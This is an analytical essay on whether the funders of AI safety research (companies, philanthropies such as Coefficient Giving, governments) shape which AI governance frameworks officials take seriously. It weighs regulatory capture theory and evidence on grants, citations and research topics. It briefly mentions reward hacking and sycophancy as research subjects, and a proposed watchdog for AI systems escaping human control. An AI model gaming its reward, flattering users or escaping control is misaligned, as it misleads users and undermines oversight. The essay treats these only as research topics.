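# Do the Funders of AI Safety Research Shape Which Governance Frameworks Are Taken Seriously?

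## The claim, its rivals and what would count as evidence

AI companies, a few large philanthropies and governments pay for most of the research on AI safety and AI governance. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. AI governance is the study and practice of controlling those systems through law, standards and company rules. Lawmakers can choose among several general approaches, or governance frameworks, from licences to lawsuits to an outright ban. Critics of the AI safety field say that its funders have narrowed this choice before lawmakers make it. Others think that a framework is taken seriously because it is workable, events favour it or voters want it.

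### The critics' claim

The claim is that money and institutional origin affect what researchers study, that this research affects which frameworks officials take seriously, and that those frameworks keep others out of consideration. Each step needs its own evidence, since a company could easily pay for a great deal of research that no official reads.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned their worry into five technical problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. A researcher who starts from that list will test and modify models, and will probably have little to say about who owns the data centres. Funding may push research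 in the same direction. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), corporate AI research leans towards work done before a model's release, such as testing and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), and pays less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. But firms may focus on that earlier work simply because nobody else has access to their unreleased models.

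How research influences officials is harder to see. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes institutions in AI safety and ethics as having substantial influence over which research agendas gain legitimacy, with effects on policymaking. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, suggest this could happen because the boundaries of an academic field affect who counts as an expert, and so who gets a place in political discussions. If officials take "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe, then someone who has spent ten years studying discriminatory hiring software does not count as a safety expert and may never be invited. The point comes from the sociology of academic disciplines in general and does not establish how often this has happened with AI.

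Critics care most about exclusion. Wang (2024) argues in *Contesting AI Safety* that terms like "catastrophic risk" support ideas of safety that mainly serve particular commercial and political interests, and that they shut down a fuller debate. This is close to the "crowding out" claim, that attention or money for one kind of AI risk comes at the expense of another. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with audits, discrimination and bias, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial damage. If each side can get its own official text, the debate has not quite been shut down, though the order of the dates might suggest a drift toward catastrophic risk.

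### Who pays

Companies employ researchers, give grants to universities and share computing power that academics could not otherwise afford. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority* reports that Google spent US$1.5 billion on a single laboratory, DeepMind, the same amount that the US federal government allocated to non-defence academic research on AI. By 2024, companies were producing 90 percent of notable AI models. A company that funds governance research has a direct interest in it because the company will have to follow any rules that result from it. It is less clear which rules a company should want, and different companies want different ones.

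Philanthropies have no product to protect, at least on paper. The largest in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for a body that would watch for signs of AI systems escaping human control, recommends philanthropic money because a watchdog should not depend on the firms it watches. This argument works only if the money is independent of the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The same paper warns that foundations close to governments can attach other kinds of conditions to their money. Large funds also exist outside the safety field. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) lists public-interest initiatives such as Current AI, which opened in 2025 with US$400 million, and Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that pledged US$500 million over five years.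 An advocate of rights-based rules funded by a foundation that supports such rules is in much the same position as a safety researcher funded by Coefficient Giving.

Governments fund universities, research programmes and AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and fund or conduct research on their risks. Governments also want to promote their industries and worry about rivals. Their announcements are a poor guide to what they fund. Despite the EU's talk of trustworthy AI, *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* cites an analysis of two decades of EU research funding in which less than a third of AI-related calls for proposals mentioned trustworthiness, privacy, or ethics and responsibility.

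### The frameworks on offer

Eight frameworks come up again and again.

- Company safety policies are developers' published plans for testing their models and for what they will do if the models show dangerous abilities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) dates the first to September 2023, when the developer Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, and counts twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025.
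- Compute thresholds impose legal duties once a developer uses more than a set number of calculations to train a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has discussed a variant that looks at the whole company, with a trigger based on its yearly spending on AI research or computing.
- Licensing would oblige a developer to get a government permit before training or releasing a model, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a drug.
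- Liability makes companies pay for harm after the fact. One version that *From Firms to Computation* (2025) mentions is strict liability for firms that deploy AI, under which a victim need not prove carelessness.
- Rights-based rules start from the person on the receiving end of an automated decision and protect that person's privacy, equal treatment or right to object.
- Competition law goes after concentrated market power, for instance by blocking a merger between an AI developer and the company that rents it computers.
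- Public ownership would put some of the infrastructure in public hands. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, argue from an openly anti-capitalist position for democratic control of it.
- A pause or ban stops the development of some kinds of AI, for a time or for good.

Legislators can combine governance frameworks. A compute threshold determines only who must comply, so a bill can pair it with a licence, a safety policy or a liability rule.

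### Regulatory capture, in two opposite forms

What critics fear is usually called regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through a particular mechanism. This excludes bad laws that no company sought and good laws that companies lobbied hard for. Two of their mechanisms matter most for research funding. Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and solutions people discuss, before anyone decides between them. Academic capture is industry influence on researchers, who then influence policymakers.

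The test has two weaknesses. First, it covers only industry, which excludes foundations. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, allow a wider reading in which other interests, such as unions or activists who value safety more than the public does, can also capture a regulation. Second, the test relies on the public interest, and people disagree about what that is. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that statutes can serve as the yardstick, so that capture means a departure from what the legislature intended. This is sensible for an old agency with an old mandate, but it gives little help to a legislature writing its first AI law.

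The classic theory of capture is about strict rules. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there. In his account, firms want rules rather than cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who take a share of it, while a barrier to entry keeps the profit with existing firms. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not approved a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

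This argument transfers easily to AI. A large developer can pay for the lawyers and testers that a licence requires, but a start-up may not be able to. Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) warns that AI safety has "enormous potential" for this sort of capture, in which powerful organisations use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts safety advocates as the Baptists in the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". In that theory, preachers sincerely campaign to close liquor shops on Sundays, and bootleggers gain the Sunday trade without having to bribe them. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, answered that not every safety rule is capture, and observed that even challengers to the big firms were asking governments to intervene. This is a fair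 objection, since firms don't usually ask for a barrier that would keep them out.

Carpenter and Moss describe the reverse case, which they call corrosive capture, in which firms push for weaker rules or enforcement than the public interest requires. A common tool is pre-emption, in which a national rule overrides state rules. US banking regulators used it in the 1990s and early 2000s to shield national banks from state mortgage laws. In the same book's closing chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is probably now considerably more common than pressure to expand it. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had the same worry about AI.

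Under Stigler's theory a strict licensing law suggests capture, and under Carpenter's so does the absence of one. Coglianese notes in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* (The Regulatory Review) that the political left tends to see capture in weak laws and the right in strict ones. Anyone who applies both theories loosely enough can find capture in any outcome. To avoid this, a researcher has to establish what a particular funder wanted before looking at what it got.

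Even then, a match between the two proves little. Stigler thought one could infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. He found that in the early 1930s, US states set tighter truck weight limits where railway hauls were shorter, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains. Carpenter and Moss think this standard is far too easy to meet, because every regulation moves money around and someone always gains. They want a stated account of the public interest that others can dispute, a policy shift away from it and towards the industry, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. In the same volume, Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* adds that a match between policy and industry wishes may reflect ordinary representation, or public and private interests that happen to coincide. In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio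 Commission refused to widen the broadcast band. Existing stations gained, and later writers commonly credited their quiet influence. Moss and Carpenter report that a closer study found essentially no evidence of it. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

### Five explanations for the same law

When a framework that suits a funder advances, there are at least five competing explanations. One is funder influence, where money changes what researchers study or recommend. Another is funder selection, where the funder picks people who already agree with it, and its money buys them staff, papers and meetings without changing anyone's mind. Wei and colleagues count selection as a way for industry views to gain ground even where academic independence is intact. A disclosure rule may catch a researcher who changes a conclusion to please a sponsor, but it does nothing about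 a sincere researcher with ten times the budget of a sincere opponent. Selection can therefore skew a debate quite badly, and finding it does not clear the funder of responsibility.

Practicality is often a good alternative explanation. Officials may like a compute threshold because a number is easy to write into law and a developer can estimate its compute use before training ends. They may also rely on companies for information that nobody else has. Moss and Carpenter summarise work by Nolan McCarty in which regulators of complex industries seem to favour the industry because they depend on it for information, even while they pursue the public interest.

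The remaining two rivals are political events and public opinion. An accident or a change of government can advance a framework that had made no progress for years. According to Moss and Carpenter, political leadership and public attention affected US mine safety enforcement in addition to anything the industry did. At the Minerals Management Service, the US offshore drilling regulator that became a standard example of regulatory capture, part of the pro-industry pressure came from voters and their elected legislators.

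Suppose that a foundation gives a university group $2 million to study compulsory reporting of AI accidents. The foundation's founder owns shares in a large developer that already keeps such reports, so a reporting law would cost it almost nothing and would burden its smaller rivals. Two years later, several states pass one. The research and the law both suit the funder, but the grant may have influenced neither. The group may have been recommending accident reports for a decade, which is why the foundation chose it. The drafters may have copied an aviation statute without reading the group's work, or the states may have acted because voters were angry that a hospital chatbot had killed someone that spring.

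Suppose ten states considered the law and the group testified in five of them. If three of those five passed it, and so did three of the other five, the testimony made no visible difference. If four of the five states where the group testified had passed the law, and only one of the others, the case for influence would be much stronger. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because the group might have testified where it expected to win. More generally, Coglianese argues that anyone can observe lobbying, but finding influence requires estimating what officials would have done without it.

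### What would tell them apart

"Taken seriously" is vague, so it helps to ask which of five stages a framework has reached: researchers discuss it, someone raises it in an official hearing or consultation, legislators draft it as a bill, a legislature or agency adopts it, or an authority enforces it. The critics' claim is mostly about the early stages, where agenda-setting happens. Capture, as Wei and colleagues use the term, requires a policy outcome, which normally means looking at the later stages. A decision to drop a bill or leave a law unenforced can also be an outcome, and corrosive capture may be visible only in a strict-looking law that nobody enforces.

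A framework that advances through these stages without rich backers counts against the idea that money decides what officials will consider. One that stalls despite rich backers shows that money is not enough, unless richer opponents blocked it, so the evidence has to include funding on both sides. Showing that one framework crowded out another requires evidence that the second lost hearings, bills or grants because the first succeeded, which may not have happened in a field where total attention is growing fast.

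Dates are easy to get and surprisingly useful as evidence. Selection is the better guess if a researcher held a view before receiving the grant, while influence is more likely if the researcher adopted it when the funding began.

A sudden loss of funding is the closest thing to an experiment, if the funder withdrew for reasons unrelated to the research. Researchers who then change their subject or conclusions were probably responding to the money, while those who keep making the same argument in fewer papers were more likely selected by the funder for views they already held. If the framework keeps moving through the legislature, either it had other support or the funding had already had its effect, and only the timing can help to decide which.

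If a grantee acts against a funder's interest, for example by backing a bill the funder opposes, that is evidence against influence, and it is stronger evidence when the act harms the funder. Mild dissent is weaker evidence, since a funder may welcome a few critics among its grantees because they make the rest look independent.

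## Company money in university research on AI

The first step in the critics' claim is that money influences research. University researchers are the best group to test this on, because governments seek their advice expecting it to be independent of industry.

### Grants and the tobacco comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to count how many professors take company money. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies. They could establish the funding of 149, of whom 77 (52 percent) had received company money at some point. Among professors with at least one recent paper on the ethics of AI, the share was 19 of 33 (58 percent). It rose to 32 of 33 when the count included PhD funding, internships and past jobs.

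Funding was unknown for 118 of the 267 professors, so the true share with company money could be anywhere from 29 to 73 percent. The ethics group included anyone with at least one ethics paper in about five years. Among all the AI professors with known funding, 48 of 83 had company money. That is 58 percent, the same share as in the ethics group, so companies don't appear to have made a special effort to buy ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla also didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, so their count cannot show that the money changed anyone's conclusions.

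Their argument that it might have done so relies on a comparison with the tobacco industry. In the 1950s the US tobacco industry set up a research fund, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which by 1986 boasted of $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They refused any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or that smoking is dangerous, and most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Much of that research was good, and the companies could also present it to juries.

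Historians know the tobacco industry's motive because litigation forced out its internal documents. Nobody has a comparable archive for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that these companies intend to distort research. They concede that the harms of AI are much harder to pin down than a death from lung cancer. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, after early readers could not see how funding might sway anyone. The comparison suggests what to look for, but it is poor evidence that the same things have happened in AI research. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, so he would count as having industry ties on the paper's broader measure.

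Evidence from conference sponsorship needs the same caution. Google sponsored FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, in each of the three years that Abdalla and Abdalla checked, and Microsoft and Facebook did so in two. At NeurIPS, the top machine learning conference, every ethics workshop but one between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent job at a large technology company. The exception was about finance and featured the heads of AI at four big banks. But Wang (2026), in *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, found corporate sponsors at 168 of 172 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, so FAccT's sponsorship may only reflect normal practice in computer science.

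Who runs the event probably matters more than who sponsors it. In a survey for *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), one participant complained that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research", while others hoped that industry could find a way to contribute. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites earlier research according to which corporate capture of FAccT led to conflicts of interest in peer review. Such conflicts would be a more serious problem than sponsorship, since reviewers decide which papers get in.

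### Computers and data

University researchers can refuse a company's grant more easily than they can do without its computers. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argued that the celebrated advances in AI of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, and that the few companies controlling these resources therefore have significant influence over universities that want to study AI. She compares this to the Cold War, when US military dominance of science shaped what academics studied and led to dissenters being punished. Whittaker also accuses companies of "funding and elevating their weakest critics", meaning ethics bodies that take the industry's present form for granted. This is a charge of funder selection, in which companies choose which sincere critics to make prominent.

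Her essay is a historical argument without a sample, so readers cannot tell from it how many ethics centres fit the description. "Weakest" is also her own judgement. Someone who thinks biased code is the main problem would not accept that an institute working on it is a weak critic.

Part of her argument is testable, though. Governments have begun to build shared computing for researchers, and *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource and Britain's Isambard-AI among the examples. If dependence on company computers steers researchers towards certain topics, researchers who get time on public machines should drift towards other topics. But public supercomputers can't supply the records of how people use a chatbot, which stay with the company that runs it.

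### What companies and universities publish

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They used an OpenAI model to help select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by subject. They split the credit for papers with authors from several institutions.

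Companies were increasingly favoring alignment and testing, and research on ethics and bias had come to be done mostly at universities. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for eight high-risk topics that arise once a system is in use. These topics accounted for only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. The counts below are theirs, and the percentages are each count divided by the group's total number of generative AI papers.

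| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
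| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Companies devote a smaller share of their papers than universities do to medicine and misinformation, but about twice the share to accuracy, even though a chatbot that invents facts embarrasses its maker. This is plausibly because companies study the problems that put customers off. The two groups look similar on the remaining topics, although several counts are tiny and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words. Companies also gave a slightly larger share of their output to safety and reliability in general (16 percent, against 12 percent at the universities).

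Universities also neglect most of these topics. Company influence could be the reason, but a lack of data would have the same effect. Strauss and colleagues recorded where authors worked, not who paid for the university papers, so their figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations. They blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that they say spread through the companies and then into centres at Berkeley and Stanford. Philanthropic money could explain that spread just as well as company money could. The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded Strauss and colleagues. Their main recommendation, outside access to company data, would help researchers like themselves.

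Defenders of company research reply that firms study what only they can see. That may explain the focus on unreleased models, but only the companies have complete records of how their products behave in use, so by the same reasoning they should also lead research on deployed systems. Strauss and colleagues think companies hold back from this research because detailed logs can reveal bias or manipulation, and firms don't want to publicize their liabilities. Protecting users' privacy is probably another, more innocent reason.

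### Who gets cited

Company-funded papers are also cited more often. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified their funders from the acknowledgements. The company-funded share rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022, the last year of data. Between 2018 and 2022, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding.

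This is a big gap, but funding may explain little of it. Companies recruit people who already have a following, and a paper that introduces a popular tool, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch, gets cited by everyone who uses the tool. The correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133. Gnewuch and colleagues interpret this as funding accounting for 13.3 percent of the variation, but squaring the correlation, which is the usual method, gives less than 2 percent.

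Two of their other findings are weaker than they sound. The first is that 12 percent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of unfunded ones. These figures are based on the h5-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each. The index was 570 for the 4,801 company-funded papers and 893 for the 25,190 papers with other funding. Dividing each index by the number of papers gives the 12 and 4 percent, but a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper with other funding needed 893. The second finding is that company-funded research is insular. Company-funded papers do cite one another slightly more than average, but on the same measure papers in each of the other two groups cite one another even more.

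### Ways to skew the record without faking anything

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways a company can distort the scientific record, typically without fraud. Most of its examples come from social media.

A company can skew the evidence from its own research in three ways. It can withhold findings, as Meta did with internal studies of Instagram's effect on teenagers' mental health, which became public only when Frances Haugen leaked them. It can publish selectively. Facebook employees reported that one intervention had substantially reduced hate speech, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no Facebook paper on an intervention that failed. It can also choose a study design that suits it. When Meta's researchers measured the platform's benefits for well-being, they used a lenient test of statistical significance.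 A later collaboration on the 2020 US election used a stricter test, under which a 2.6 percent fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform no longer counted as significant. The stricter test is good practice in a study with many outcomes, but the complaint is that Meta's researchers did not test the benefits as strictly.

The other three involve outsiders. Companies can fund researchers whose topics suit them, as Coca-Cola did with extensive research on sedentary living as a cause of obesity. They can obstruct independent researchers, as X did when it told some of them to delete all the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. Or they can give researchers access on restrictive terms. In a project that Meta runs with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit, four laboratories will receive data on teenage users but may not ask what those teenagers saw, so they will not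 find out if particular posts are doing the harm.

There is less evidence that AI developers do these things. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", which affects Google's staff and perhaps their university co-authors. But company staff also publish findings that embarrass their employers. Strauss and colleagues point to research from Anthropic on sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and on reward hacking. A company that wanted only flattering papers would be unlikely to release these. However, such faults are common across the industry, so admitting them does little to put one firm at a disadvantage, and readers can't tell from the published papers what went unpublished.

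### Medicine as a benchmark

The effect of sponsorship is much better documented in medicine. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, studies funded by drug and device manufacturers routinely report higher effectiveness than other studies do. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Funders can produce such results just by choosing which researchers to support. Drug companies once funded and promoted heart researchers whose methods tended to indicate that anti-arrhythmic drugs were safe and effective, and many of those researchers became leaders of their field without changing their views.

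There are reasons to expect something similar in AI. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) notes that conflicts of interest often influence people without their awareness, and computer scientists are presumably no better than cardiologists at noticing them. Medicine also has safeguards that AI research mostly lacks, such as public registries of clinical trials. Some disciplines are only now asking for basic safeguards. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) reports that in July 2026 philosophers were petitioning their journals for disclosure rules because philosophers' ties to industry had multiplied within five years.

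The size of the sponsorship effect in drug trials should not be applied to papers on AI policy. Reviewers can compare sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drug because the trials address nearly the same question. A paper that recommends licensing and a paper that recommends liability have no common outcome to compare, and their recommendations depend partly on values. AI also has fewer independent studies to use as a baseline. MIT Sloan, the business school, reports that drug research is split roughly evenly between universities and industry, while industry builds 96 percent of the largest AI models.

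### Topics, conclusions and policy

The most careful count so far comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 percent of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20 percent showed any such tie in the paper itself. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and sparse in research on how the platforms work. Two of the study's four authors disclose that they belong to a research centre that has taken money from Microsoft.

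Here company money and research topics are correlated, in a direction that suits the companies. The evidence on AI is weaker but consistent with this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot tell whether companies changed what researchers studied or picked researchers who were already studying those topics. They found that a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of company support, so companies at least keep going back to the same people.

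There is much less evidence on whether company funding affects researchers' conclusions. Neither the social media study nor any of the counts of AI papers compared what funded and unfunded researchers concluded about the same question. Defenders of company funding are right that a skewed choice of topics is not the same as biased results, but it may be enough to shape the policy agenda. An official who reads a hundred sound papers on careless users and ten on platform design will probably think of warning labels.

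The link to policy is the least tested. In the social media study, papers with company ties received about twice as much attention as the rest, and policy documents cited them more often. Better data, a good press office or famous authors could each explain this, and the citations may not have affected any policy. Abdalla and Abdalla offer anecdotes about technology companies more broadly. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning the funding, and a former employee in Google's policy department described having used a professor to influence policy. Both anecdotes show a company presenting favorable research to policymakers, but neither shows whether the research persuaded them.

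## The philanthropies that built the AI safety field

Most AI safety organisations outside the companies depend on donations, whereas a professor who turns down a grant from Google still has a salary. For most of the field's history, a few rich people and their advisers supplied the bulk of the money.

### Who paid, and how much

In 2017 the world spent roughly $9 million on AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna became the field's most important donors. Their foundation, Good Ventures, took advice from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. According to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Open Philanthropy's founders and many of its early employees sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Effective altruists look for problems that are large,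 solvable and neglected, and AI catastrophe was clearly neglected. The couple's early gifts included $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit arm in 2017, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025).

By the end of 2024, Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety, roughly 12 percent of its total giving. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its decisions have also become faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and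 a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute took 12 days from the first conversation.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, more than in its previous four years combined. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. By August it had given about $32 million to AI safety, and it closed that November when FTX went bankrupt.

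Except for Coefficient's own, the figures below are rough estimates from public statements. Some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Source of the money | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
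| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |

Coefficient accounts for about 70 percent of the 2025 total. Its share should drop below 60 percent in 2026, even though its giving nearly triples, because the other funders' giving is growing faster. Coefficient's money still comes mostly from one couple. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that other donors supplied over $200 million of what Coefficient directed in 2025. Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all causes that year, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026).

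Coefficient Giving acknowledged in October 2025 that it held a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and asked other donors to correct its "blind spots". Many of its top grantees want to get less than half their money from any single source.

### How grants make a field

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how these donations produced a field. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine four of its activities: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting the arrival of advanced AI, writing research papers, and running prize competitions.

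The Future Fund paid for work of all four kinds in about six months. It gave about $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum among other projects, and $490,000 to ML Safety Scholars, a training programme. It also gave $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell, $250,000 towards a survey of AI researchers on when they expected machines to outperform people, and $30,000 for prizes at a computer vision conference.

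Together these activities recruit people. A student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes career advice from an organisation such as 80,000 Hours and applies to a training programme. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to one such programme, MATS, had grown about twentyfold in three years, and that a close-knit group of donors linked to effective altruism funds a large part of this training. Graduates go to AI companies, universities and non-profits, others reach government through policy fellowships and think tanks such as RAND, and some become grantmakers.

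People who find the idea of an AI catastrophe silly tend to leave this route early, and the ones who stay get the salaries and introductions, so nobody has to tell anyone what to conclude. Funder selection therefore operates across a whole profession. But a similar account could probably be written of climate science or public health. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not examine AI ethics in the same depth, so their work can't show that AI safety recruits more narrowly than its critics do.

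Grantmakers may also affect what these recruits study. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what individual parts of a model do, attracted a surge of young researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics quoted in Transformer, joked, "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." This is the best example of funder influence in the field, but the claim comes from rivals and bystanders, and it concerns a technical method whose researchers could favour licensing, liability or no law at all.

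### What happened after FTX

The end of the Future Fund came close to an experiment that could separate funders' influence on researchers from their selection of whom to fund. The money stopped because of fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange, which was unrelated to anyone's research. Many organisations had planned around promised grants, and some had to return money they had already received.

A grantee's project could continue under a new donor or as a company. AI Impacts, which had received the $250,000 for its survey, got $341,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023 and ran the survey again that autumn with nearly four times as many respondents. Ought had received $5 million to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, and in 2023 it spun Elicit off as a company, which then had to please customers.

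AI Impacts fits selection better than influence, since it continued the same work after the Future Fund was gone. But the replacement money came from a donor with similar worries, so a researcher who had adopted those worries to please the Future Fund would have had no reason to drop them. A real test would have required the funding to end without a like-minded donor replacing it.

The timing also makes FTX's collapse a poor natural experiment. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the attention it brought to AI could easily have hidden any effect of the lost grants on research topics. The episode does show that the field could lose a large donor without abandoning its subject, though losing Coefficient would be a much harsher test.

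### Did safety push out ethics?

The field said to be crowded out is usually AI ethics, which studies harms that AI already causes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* maps co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. These were selected, using keywords and then a language model, from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs of researchers were connected within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 percent when the field labels were shuffled at random.

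The split between safety and ethics research is real but easy to exaggerate. Among authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51 percent had used both safety and ethics vocabulary. The study also stresses that 58 percent of the shortest paths between the camps run through the best-connected 1 percent of authors. This is weak evidence that the connection is fragile, because the figure was still 52.9 percent when the labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration arises because a few people in any field have a great many co-authors.

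The size of each camp matters more to the crowding-out claim than the distance between them. The sample has 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, and the yearly total of safety and ethics papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Ethics research did not disappear while safety money grew. However, the sample includes conferences devoted to ethics and excludes preprints and web forums, where safety researchers publish much of their work, so the near-equal counts are weak evidence of the true balance. The study also has no data on who paid for any of the papers.

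The effect on public attention is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more.

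This is good evidence against the simplest version of the crowding-out claim, in which worry is a fixed quantity. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a legislative committee with time for one AI hearing has to choose a subject, while a voter can worry about two things at once. A few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of conferences and briefings.

If Coefficient had withheld money from AI safety, it would more likely have spent it on one of its other main causes, such as global health, farm animals or preventing pandemics, than on work like auditing hiring software. Crowding out is more plausible where both camps compete for the same thing, such as a university post or a place on an advisory panel.

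### The foundations behind AI ethics

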